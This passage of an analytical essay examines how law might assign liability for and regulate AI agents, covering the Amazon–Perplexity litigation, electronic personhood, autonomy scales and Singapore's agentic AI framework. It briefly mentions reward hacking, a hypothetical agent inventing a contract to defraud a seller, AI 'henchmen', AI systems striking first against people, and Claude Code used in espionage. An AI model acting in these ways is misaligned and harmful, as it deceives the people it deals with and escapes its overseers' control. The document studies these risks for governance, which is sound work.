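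Amazon then turned to contract law. The court had said that Amazon could still control access through its customer terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, with a notice that an unauthorised AI agent breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If it is the customer who enters the site, the customer may also be in breach of those conditions.

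Amazon's case against Perplexity continues. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, a federal judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). As of late 2026, then, a browsing agent counts as its user under the hacking law, at least on the facts the appeals court considered, but no court has settled its status under other laws.

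### Objective standards for people

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) defend a version of the tool view in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They call AI programs agents because the programs act for human principals, but argue that current programs have no intentions in the human sense. This lack of intentions creates a problem wherever liability depends on a state of mind. Suppose the café's agent gets credit from the seller by inventing a large catering contract. Fraud usually requires someone to know that a statement is false, and in this case nobody does.

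They propose using objective standards. The law can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would bear these duties, and should owe no less care than if they had used a person. In the invented catering contract, a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have let the agent make financial claims without checking them against the café's accounts.

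A negligence standard avoids any inquiry into a program's mind, but it requires a court to decide what reasonable design is, with little settled practice for comparison. A developer and a café owner may also each have taken reasonable care. Strict liability would settle who pays in that case, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

Kolt uses economics to reach similar conclusions about responsibility. When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), the principal usually knows less about what the agent is doing, and their interests may differ. Employers respond with incentives, monitoring and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt argues that these work poorly on AI agents, which have no use for money and no career to lose. Developers can reward a model during training, but it may learn to score well on the reward measure without doing what the person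 wants.

Agents can be monitored but, as with the bank clerk's reviews, checking every decision takes time and may cost more than the agent saves. Kolt also stresses that an agent's reasons may be impossible to interpret, so the reviewer could see 4,000 bags on the order and still not learn why. He therefore wants rules that make agents visible, for instance by identifying them to the people they deal with, and that give developers and deployers reasons to prevent harm. Amazon raises the same problem when it complains that Comet and Muse do not identify themselves, although it also wants to know which agents to block.

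### Duties without personality

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, even though agents have no rights and are not legal persons. Developers would design agents to refuse illegal instructions. Their main worry is the "AI henchman", an agent that commits crimes for its user without the fear of prison or the conscience that might stop a human accomplice. They are especially concerned about the use of such agents in government, because an official who wants to break the law often needs help from subordinates, who could refuse.

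The duty gives engineers a standard to design to and courts a way to describe what went wrong. If an agent lies to the coffee seller, a court can say that the agent breached a duty not to defraud, then decide which people should have prevented it. People and companies would still pay compensation. But agents would have to interpret the law, which can be uncertain and differs from place to place, and someone would have to test whether they obey it. The proposal would also do little for the café owner in the original example, because ordering too much coffee is legal. The agent would need a further duty to follow her instructions.

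### Electronic persons

Legal personality would go further, because the agent could own assets, make contracts in its own name and appear in court. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", making them responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register. More than 150 experts opposed electronic personhood in an open letter the following year, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

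*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, gives a different reason for granting AI systems rights. It considers future systems whose own goals conflict with people's. Each side may fear that the other will disable it, and so have a reason to strike first, even though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein propose rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, because an AI that expects to gain from years of trade has something to lose by attacking. For example, if trade were worth 10 units a year to the AI and a successful attack were worth 50, it would do better by trading as long as it expected trade to last more than five years.

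This argument is about safety and doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. It fails if an AI could take everything it would otherwise trade for, or if it expects people to revoke its rights. Any wealth the AI accumulated could also make a later attack easier. The argument applies to the café's shopping agent only if that agent has lasting goals of its own.

Legal personality faces several objections as a way to compensate victims. An electronic person may own nothing, which would make a judgment against it worthless. It could also shield the company behind it. Suppose the café sets up its shopping agent as an electronic person with $5,000, and the agent then incurs the $80,000 debt. If the seller can sue only the electronic person, the seller loses $75,000. It is also hard to identify which agent is liable. A thousand customers may run copies of one model, and the developer may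 replace the model overnight, so it is not obvious whether the agent that signed a contract one day still exists the next.

Supporters of electronic personhood reply that the law solved similar problems for companies, which also have no bodies and may have no assets. A register could name the person behind each deployed agent and identify the agent by number, so that its legal existence would continue if the model were replaced. Legislators could require a minimum amount of capital, or insurance of, say, $100,000. Courts could hold people liable if they had set up an electronic person to cheat creditors.

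These answers are workable, but they rely mostly on insurance, which doesn't require an electronic person. Car owners insure cars that have no legal personality. The case for personality is stronger when nobody can establish which of several companies was at fault for an accident, because the victim could claim from the agent's fund and leave the companies to argue among themselves. However, a compensation fund could also pay the victim before fault is settled, without making the agent a legal person.

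### Legislatures and the Law Commission

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and a 2024 Utah law bars public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from owning property, running companies or marrying.

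These measures stop a company from shifting liability to an electronic person, much as California's AB 316 stops it from blaming the AI in court. Only the Ohio bill specifies who should pay instead, and it would place responsibility mainly on owners and users. The other laws would not change the café owner's debt. Their effect on O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is less certain, since an agent with duties and no rights may not be a "person".

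The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, took a more open view in its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. The paper examined how autonomy, opacity and long chains of suppliers could leave a victim with nobody to sue. It raised legal personality for AI as a possible but radical response, set out arguments on both sides and made no proposal. In September 2025 the Commission added reviews of product liability and of automated decisions by public bodies to its programme of work, but did not add a project on AI personality.

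### Six regimes and an empty layer

A textbook published as a preprint in October 2026 tried to measure how much AI regulation covers agents. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) divide an AI system into eight layers. Four are classical (source data, retrieval, model and output) and four agentic (memory, agent, action and feedback). They score how far each of six regimes reaches each layer:

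- 0 if no provision reaches it;
- 1 if a provision reaches it only indirectly, or if the guidance is voluntary;
- 2 if a general duty reaches it;
- 3 if a specific and enforceable duty targets it.

The classical layers average 1.9 and the agentic layers 1.0. The agent layer, which concerns delegation and the authority to act, averages 0.3.

| Regime | Agent layer | Average of the four agentic layers | Basis for the agent score |
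|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0 | 1.00 | None |
| India's data protection law | 0 | 0.75 | None |
| China's rules | 0 | 1.00 | A safety framework names agents |
| US federal and state law | 0 | 0.50 | Section 14 of the electronic transactions act |
| US standards institute's AI risk framework (voluntary) | 1 | 1.25 | Mentions agentic use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 management standard (voluntary) | 1 | 1.25 | Lists autonomy as a risk factor |

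Darapaneni and colleagues call the scores their own reading of the texts, "not a measurement", and give a basis for each so that readers can change it. The American score for the agent layer is the obvious one to change, because section 14 is enforceable law about electronic agents yet scores zero, while a mention in a voluntary framework scores one. Their scale gives a one to any provision that reaches a layer indirectly, which would cover section 14 even if it only recognises contracts and doesn't limit what an agent may do. If the United States scored one, the average for the agent layer would rise from 0.33 to 0.5, and three regimes would have a zero instead of four. A score of two would bring the American average for the agentic layers to 1.00, level with the EU and China.

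A low score can also reflect a decision to regulate something other than data or AI. India's government has said that existing law is sufficient and that sectoral regulators and an incident database should come before new legislation. Lenders already have duties when making credit decisions, whether a clerk, a formula or an agent makes them. The scoring covers only rules for data and AI, so it leaves out most of the contract and negligence law that would decide the café's case.

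The scores indicate a real gap where no other rule supplies what is missing. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a medical system that books a test even though the patient's file records that she declines further testing. They argue that the system could comply with every applicable instrument and that none of them would have prevented the booking or recorded why it happened. A liability claim might compensate the patient afterwards, but only if she could prove what the system had done.

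The coffee order has a similar gap. Contract law makes it fairly clear who pays, even though the agent layer gets a zero. But the rules behind that zero apparently don't require the developer of an ordinary shopping agent to keep a record of the owner's request. Without one, the owner may be unable to show that she asked for only 40 bags.

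## Degrees of agency as triggers for obligations

A law that required developers to keep such records would first have to specify which software it covers. The café's shopping agent places one order when the owner asks for it. Another program might run a supermarket's purchasing for months and rarely consult anyone. Both choose their own intermediate steps, so both are AI agents, but few people would want identical rules for them. Some researchers therefore propose measuring a system's degree of agency, meaning how far it acts on its own toward goals, and basing its developer's duties on the result.

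### From a category to a quantity

Two papers from 2023 described agency as a matter of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Alan Chan and co-authors, listed four characteristics that make a system more agentic: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a person in between, it aims at a particular objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. The paper did not draw a line between agents and other software. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* used "agenticness" for how far a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapt to surprises and work with little direct supervision. Neither paper supplied a numerical scale.

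Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, did. They grade four properties from 0 to 5:

- autonomy: how far the system acts without outside direction, on a scale adapted from SAE's driving levels;
- efficacy: how much it can change, and in what kind of environment;
- goal complexity: whether it pursues one simple aim or breaks a large one into many parts that it has to balance;
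- generality: how many kinds of task it can handle.

They then scored four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Efficacy is the hardest of these to score. A system that only observes gets 0, and one with full control of a physical environment gets 5. In between, the score depends on whether the environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning the system affects the world only through people. An agent that pays a supplier through a bank's software fits none of these categories well, because the money is real, no person is involved and the agent touches no physical object. Many of the agents that new rules are meant to cover are like this.

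*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures only autonomy, which it defines by the role left to the user. The café's agent could work at any of the paper's five levels.

| Level | The user is... | How the café would order coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The owner chooses the seller and the quantity, and the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | a collaborator | She and the agent divide the work, and she can take over at any time |
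| 3 | a consultant | The agent plans the order and asks which beans she prefers |
| 4 | an approver | The agent does everything but waits for her approval before it pays |
| 5 | an observer | The agent orders, and she can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, because the same model and tools can be used at every level of autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which, as they use the term, depends partly on the available tools. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

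A statute that referred to "level 3 autonomy" would have to name the scale. Staufer and colleagues treat level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as equivalent to level 2 on Feng's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, includes a scale on which the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it. On Feng's scale, the consultant is the user of an agent that has taken the initiative. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level by the most complex tasks it can complete at a chosen success rate, which measures ability, as METR's time horizon does.

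### The scales in use

Staufer and colleagues used public information to apply Feng's levels to the 30 products in their index. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. But one product can cover most of the scale. An ordinary chat with ChatGPT is at level 1, while its "deep research" mode is at 3 to 5. Business software that lets a company build its own agents is typically at level 1 or 2 while an employee sets up the agent, and often at 3 to 5 once the agent is running. A law would have to specify whether it classifies the product, the mode or the finished agent.

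An agent's autonomy also depends on who uses it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked software developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities. The answers varied much more between developers than between activities, although about 70% of the variation came from neither. A company that sells a coding agent therefore can't determine the agent's level of autonomy just by listing its intended tasks.

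A higher degree of agency does not necessarily mean more danger. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for what they do during a task and once for what they do when nobody is using them. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must remain active after the rater has removed every prompt, schedule and outside event that could trigger it. Airi, a companion program, averaged 3.71 during use and 3.86 while idle, while Claude Code averaged 2.29 and 0.57. Presgraves, who developed Airi and was the only rater, acknowledges the conflict of interest.

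Even if the scores are right, they rank a companion program well above a coding agent that has already been used in serious attacks. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) report in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code for espionage against roughly 30 targets, and that the agent carried out 80–90% of the attack by itself. Because the agent was acting on instructions, a test of what a system does unprompted gives it a low score.

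In Anthropic's study of how much autonomy people give its agents, Claude rated 998,481 agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy. Anthropic then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether computer systems were running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The exact figures deserve little weight because a model produced them and saw each action in isolation. But a duty triggered by autonomy alone would probably cover the system checks and not the handling of reactive chemicals.

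### Would two raters agree?

If a score determines a company's duties, two competent people should give the same system roughly the same score. Researchers often measure such agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. According to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a value above 0.667 conventionally supports tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 supports strong claims.

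Judgements about autonomy often fall short of that level of agreement. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), agreement among AI experts was 0.539 on how far AI could automate each work task and 0.511 on how much human involvement it needed. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three people judged what an agent should do in 156 situations. Their alpha was 0.437 with four possible responses, including acting, asking first and refusing, and 0.543 when the researchers reduced the answers to acting or not acting.

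Raters agree much more closely on some questions than on others. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates how mature agents are, reports an alpha of 0.95 on whether developers had specified the inputs to an agent's tools, but 0.34 on whether the set of tools was coherent. A low alpha does not always mean that raters disagreed. On another item, alpha was 0.00 even though 75 of the 76 ratings were identical, because alpha corrects for chance agreement, which is very high when nearly every system gets the same rating. None of these studies had several people rate the agency of the same systems, so it is unclear how closely raters would agree on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores. The results suggest that a regulator should ask about specific, checkable facts.

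Feng and colleagues propose replacing some of this judgement with a test that sets an agent's level by the least help it needs to reach a target success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first works alone, and if it reaches the target, it is at level 5. If not, a user starts approving or rejecting its proposals, then also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. Finding the level of a level 1 agent could take five rounds. The result also depends on the target the evaluator chooses. An agent that completed 60% of the tasks alone but needed advice to reach 90% would be at level 5 if the target were 60% and level 3 if it were 90%.

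### Cut-offs

The simplest way to tie obligations to degrees of agency is to set a single cut-off above which an obligation applies. Some researchers want a cut-off at the top of the scale, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. A single cut-off is easy to specify, but it gives developers a reason to build systems that fall just below it.

Suppose a law imposes duties costing €60,000 a year on agents at level 4 or above. The café's agent is at level 4, so its developer adds a box labelled "Any preferences?" to the first screen and describes the users as consultants. The change costs almost nothing. If most users leave the box blank, the agent works as before and the developer saves nearly €60,000.

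Avoiding a cut-off is sometimes good. If the developer instead made the agent stop and discuss each large order with the owner, the law would have made the agent safer without anyone filing a document. Avoidance is a problem when an easy change lowers the score but not the risk. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs a simple approval to do the same. The first is at level 5 and the second at level 4, but the risks are similar if users readily approve.

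The wording of a level can make such changes easier. On the scale in *Recursive Governance* (2026), an agent scores 1 out of 5 if every action needs explicit approval, and 2 if a person may intervene but the action goes ahead after a set time. An agent that waits five seconds and one that waits five hours both score 2. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by separating agents that act only after required approval from those that act without it. An agent that goes ahead when the wait ends belongs to the second group, however long the wait.

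### Tiers

With several tiers, each step up costs a developer less, so staying just below it saves less. If the €60,000 came in three steps of €20,000, the box on the first screen would save €20,000 instead of €60,000. There would be three boundaries to argue about instead of one, but each argument would matter less.

Liu and colleagues sort agents into three tiers. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data, and average the scores. To stop the average from hiding a serious risk, they put an agent in the top tier if any dimension scores 3 or if it is at Feng's level 5. Their hypothetical tool-using agent averages 2.08, but this rule puts it in the top tier.

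The average score has no effect under the published rules. The lowest tier requires a score of 1 on every dimension, and a single 2 is enough for the middle tier, so the highest score determines the tier. This is cautious, but it means systems reach the top tier easily. Long-term memory alone scores 3, so an assistant that remembers its user's favourite restaurants would get the same "rigorous" controls as one that moves money between banks.

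Tiers can also work in the opposite direction, by requiring evidence before an agent gains autonomy. *Soei* (2026) proposes that a coding agent should gain each level only after meeting set standards, and lose it automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. To release software unattended, the agent would need a signed record of where each piece of its work came from and a log that others can replay. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, instead of fixing its level in advance. These schemes give developers who want more autonomy for their agents a reason to collect evidence, rather than to understate that autonomy as they might under an ordinary cut-off.

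### Duties that rise continuously

Duties could also rise smoothly with the score. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) calculates a score from 0 to 1 based on how often a system takes the initiative and how far it controls decisions. If a law required insurance cover of €1 million multiplied by that score, an agent scoring 0.45 would need €450,000 and one scoring 0.55 would need €550,000. Developers would have no reason to keep an agent just below a particular score. Small measurement errors would also matter less than under a cut-off at 0.5, where the difference between 0.45 and 0.55 would decide whether any duty applied.

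But a sliding duty would require every company to know its agent's score precisely. With a cut-off at 0.5, a company whose agent is obviously near 0.1 can skip the measurement, whereas a sliding duty would require it to find out whether the score is 0.08 or 0.12. The score also changes. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* warns that developers can adjust a system to a desired range but cannot guarantee that it will stay there, because language models vary and users bring new tasks, so it recommends measuring autonomy continuously while the system runs. A small company would have to pay for that monitoring and could not predict months ahead how much insurance it would need.

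One compromise is to combine a threshold with graded duties. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for allocating computing power to agents based on their support among the people they affect. An agent with too little support gets none, and above the minimum its allowance rises with support up to a safety ceiling. A law on agency could likewise exempt systems that score below 0.3 and raise duties gradually from zero above that. Most simple systems would then not need precise measurement. Developers would also have little reason to stop just short of the threshold, because the duties just above it would be light.

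### Two systems and three rules

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong when a law combines several scores into one. System A reorders printer paper for an office whenever supplies run low, without asking anyone. System B switches sections of a regional power grid on and off, but an engineer must approve every operation. A regulator scores both systems from 0 to 3.

| | System A, paper | System B, power grid |
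|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 3 |
| Goal complexity | 1 | 1 |
| Generality | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |
| Covered if the total is at least 6? | No | Yes |
| Covered if any dimension scores 3? | Yes | Yes |
| Covered if it acts without approval? | Yes | No |

The total happens to give what seems the most sensible answer, because it covers the power grid and exempts the paper orders. Small changes to the two systems would reverse that result. If B's developer removes a minor function, B's generality falls to 0 and its total to 5, so the duties no longer apply, although B can still black out a city. If A's developer lets it order ink and coffee as well as paper, A's generality rises to 1 and its total to 6, so the duties apply to A.

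Adding up the scores assumes that a point of generality can make up for a point of efficacy, and that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, but nobody has shown either to be true. Weighting the scores doesn't solve this by itself, because somebody has to justify the weights. Multiplying the scores would give A a total of zero just because it does only one thing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their four scores as a profile, without a total. If a regulator added them up anyway, Waymo's car would get 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13, and these similar totals would hide the fact that only the car can hit a pedestrian.

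The rule that any 3 is enough avoids these trade-offs but has the drawback of covering the paper. The approval rule covers only the paper. It would be reasonable if the engineer's approval were reliable, but the autonomy score shows only that B asks her, not whether she reads what she approves.

### The case for a yes-or-no label

A legislature might prefer a yes-or-no definition of "agent" to scores. A company could then ask its lawyer one question before it builds anything, and the answer would not change with each customer's tasks. Inspectors could check one definition instead of four scores, which matters to an authority with few staff, such as Colorado's. The DelegationBench figures offer some support for this approach, since people agreed more often on whether the agent should act than on which of four responses was right, though they did not agree very well even on the first question.

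Users also need information they can understand at a glance, such as "You are dealing with an AI agent." Scores like "autonomy 3, efficacy 2" would mean nothing to most people.

The label "agent" still leaves some cases unclear. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for large companies, sorts systems into five levels of capability, where those at the second level "may" be AI agents and those at the third definitely are. A yes-or-no law would have to classify each second-level system as an agent or not. It would also give the paper-ordering program the same duties as an agent that manages a pension fund, so the duties would be too heavy for the program or too light for the pension fund agent.

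### Matching the duty to the measure

The label "agent" is a suitable trigger for light duties that are the same for everyone. These include telling people that they are dealing with an AI agent, identifying the agent to the websites it visits, keeping a record of what the user asked for, and providing a way to stop it. Because the duties are light, applying them to a few harmless programs does little damage. Many companies apparently don't do these things unprompted. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products and found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system was AI for 21 of them. They also found no documented way to stop four products that run autonomously.

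Heavier duties usually involve amounts, such as how many tests a developer runs, how often somebody reviews the logs or how much insurance the company carries. A scale of agency can set those amounts, preferably with each duty tied to the property that makes it necessary, which is roughly what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest. More autonomy would call for closer monitoring, and more efficacy for stricter safety measures and impact assessments. More complex goals would call for better ways to check that the system is pursuing the right ones, while generality would help determine whether one sector's rules are enough.

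On this approach, the regulator would not have to decide whether the paper-ordering program or the grid system is more of an agent. The paper-ordering program would need someone to review its purchases regularly, or just a monthly spending limit. The grid system would need a thorough safety assessment before anyone connected it, and its developer could not avoid this by removing a minor function.

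Somebody would still have to check the scores, and Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. Adding a bank login would therefore require a renewal. Renewals would be expensive for products that change every week, so certification makes most sense for agents like the one on the power grid.

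## Criteria based on what a system does

Any scale of agency requires somebody to judge how autonomous a system is. A legislature could avoid much of that judgement by dropping the question of whether software is an agent, and basing duties on facts that people can observe:

- what the system can access;
- which actions it can take without approval;
- whether anyone can undo them;
- whom they affect;
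- how long the system runs.

The EU's definition of an AI system and the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon are already based on what a system does rather than what it is called, but neither covers all five facts.

### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett advises legislators to start with the risk they want to reduce and then describe the systems that cause it. He cites the legal scholars Casey and Lemley, who saw no need for rules on whether a partly automated car is a robot, because the law can regulate unsafe driving directly.

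He lists six requirements for a legal definition and grades existing definitions of AI against them. He also grades definitions that rely on a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do.

| A good definition... | Definitions of AI | Definitions of capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fail | Fail |
| includes all the cases that do | Fail | Fail |
| clearly settles each case | Fail | Meet it |
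| makes sense to people without expert knowledge | Debatable | Meet it |
| takes little effort to apply, using information people usually have | Debatable | Meet it |
| survives technical change | Meet it | Meet it |

He admits that the grades are subjective. Even so, they show that basing a definition on a capability makes it clearer but does not ensure that it covers the right systems. His example of a rule that combines several elements would apply only to facial recognition systems used in law enforcement and built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

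Some capabilities also deserve the good grade for clarity more than others. Whether software has the login to a bank account is a yes-or-no question. But Schuett also counts the ability to make decisions "without human involvement" as a capability, and the bank could dispute whether its clerk was involved.

Some scholars would rather let courts work out what AI means, since courts have dealt with vague terms before. One reply is that judges would need a definition that met the same requirements as one written by lawmakers, so this would only change who has to write it.

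### Singapore's framework

Singapore takes a similar approach in voluntary official guidance for companies. Its digital ministry (MDDI) launched the guidance on 22 January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Raji and Bashir knew of no other formal framework for agentic AI at the time. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the guidance, published a revised version in May after more than 60 companies commented.

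IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, such as whether it can only read a database or also change it. Autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. Access to sensitive data, permission to change things and actions that are hard to reverse make a possible harm more severe, while autonomy and complicated tasks make it more likely. Access to outside systems makes harm both more severe and more likely, because the agent can leak data to those systems and attackers can send it instructions through them.

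These factors are the basis for recommending that a company give each agent only the access its task needs and have a person approve irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. An agent that follows a fixed procedure is less likely to go wrong, but it still needs these limits if it can move money.

Dayos, a software company that IMDA uses as a case study, scored each type of request to its IT helpdesk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It takes no part in the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The agent therefore has three sets of controls, depending on the action, which a single label for the whole agent would not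 allow.

Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible, so a reviewer only audits some of those requests afterwards. That seems too optimistic. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, the company can withdraw it after the next audit, but the person may already have copied the files.

### Four failures in official definitions

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that official definitions of agentic AI concentrate on the wrong features. They compared eleven texts with documentation from six AI developers, and found four recurring failures:

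- crediting software with human faculties such as reasoning or judgement;
- reserving the term for groups of cooperating agents, although one model with tools and a loop is enough;
- treating autonomy as a matter of degree, although adding a loop changes the structure of the system;
- describing a system as learning when its software only feeds stored text back into a model whose weights stay fixed.

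They worry that lawmakers who think in these terms will try to regulate a program's "judgement" instead of the permissions and surrounding code that determine what it can do.

Osmond and Jego say they chose texts that directly define autonomous or agentic AI and that each matter in the regulatory tradition they come from. Yet by their own account, four of the eleven don't define agentic AI: the AI Act, the G7 and OECD principles, NIST's risk framework, and Singapore's framework. Two others are an academic working paper and a bank's media release. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people write about agents than of what is wrong with the law.

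For Singapore, Osmond and Jego used the general AI framework of 2020, although the agentic AI framework had come out two months before their paper. The agentic framework does better on their four tests. Its January version, as Raji and Bashir quote it, says agents have "some degree of independent planning and action taking". Osmond and Jego object to human words such as "planning", though their own proposed definition has agents "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". In May, IMDA added "decision-making" and called the model the agent's "brain", so the wording now does slightly worse on this test. However, the May version says that an agentic system can consist of a single agent, and it correctly describes memory as stored information that the model can use.

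IMDA reasonably treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A system either has a loop or doesn't, but within the loop a person may approve every step, one step in ten or none. Although IMDA uses human vocabulary, most of its technical advice concerns tools, permissions and isolation, so in this case, at least, it still addressed what Osmond and Jego want it to regulate.

Their criticism of the bank is stronger. In a media release announcing a system that drafts reports on the sources of clients' wealth, Bank of Singapore described agentic AI as software with "intelligent initiative" that can "independently start tasks". According to IMDA, the agents in the bank's system for this work run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people approve the result. Anyone classifying the system correctly would therefore have to go by its settings, because the bank's publicity would give the wrong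 answer.

### How to check the facts

The company that runs a system (the operator) has most of the evidence, so it would usually check first. An inspector could repeat some of the checks.

| Fact | Evidence | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | List of logins and permissions; attempts to open something that is not on it | Operator, then an inspector | Before use and after each change |
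| Actions without approval | Access settings; attempts at forbidden actions | Operator or a hired tester | Before use and after each change |
| Reversibility | A trial reversal, such as restoring a backup | Operator's technical staff | Before use, then regularly |
| People affected | Logs of recipients and changed records; complaints | Operator, then an inspector | During use |
| Running time | Logs; list of scheduled jobs | Operator, then an inspector | During use |

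A permission list limits an agent only to the extent that it is enforced. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems, and then five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to let users choose only between constant permission requests and AI guardrails that decide what to allow. An inspector therefore needs to know whether "cannot delete files" on a list means that deletion is technically impossible or that a model usually prevents it. IMDA recommends blocking a tool outright rather than instructing the agent not to use it.

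A list also shows only the outer limits of what an agent may do. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explains that permissions granted at installation don't suit agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on what it encounters while running. Testers therefore have to try the system. In another of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel tested a property developer's internal agent across four areas of the business, using seven user accounts. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered the conversation towards information those users were not allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

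Knowing all of an agent's permissions would not reveal whether it is doing what its user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A spending limit would have stopped the café's order for 4,000 bags of coffee, but not an order for 40 bags of the wrong kind.

### Access that changes after approval

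An agent's abilities can change after an inspector approves it. Its owner might connect it to the payroll system, or the agent might extend its own abilities. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do whatever the package can do.

The paper suggests tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its configuration, including its model, standing instructions, list of tools and memory. Any change would alter the fingerprint and invalidate the credentials until somebody authorised the new version. This is attractive for tools and models because nobody has to remember to report a change. It is harder to apply to memory, since an agent that takes notes would need a new authorisation after every conversation.

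EU law has a similar idea, but its test requires more judgement. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a "substantial modification" legally creates a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that behaviour the provider anticipated does not count, but that combining tools in ways nobody documented might. They argue that nobody can measure such a change unless the provider keeps versioned records of the agent's state as it runs.

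Companies can also choose changes that look small. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer could steer a model with prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that the modification was not substantial, even if the effect was the same. Reclassification based on permissions is harder to avoid, because a new bank login adds a permission whether the model was prompted or retrained to use it. A company could still request every permission on the first day to avoid reclassifying the agent later, but it would have a good reason not to, because the heaviest duties would then apply from the start.

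IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to prompts, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions.

### Systems in parts

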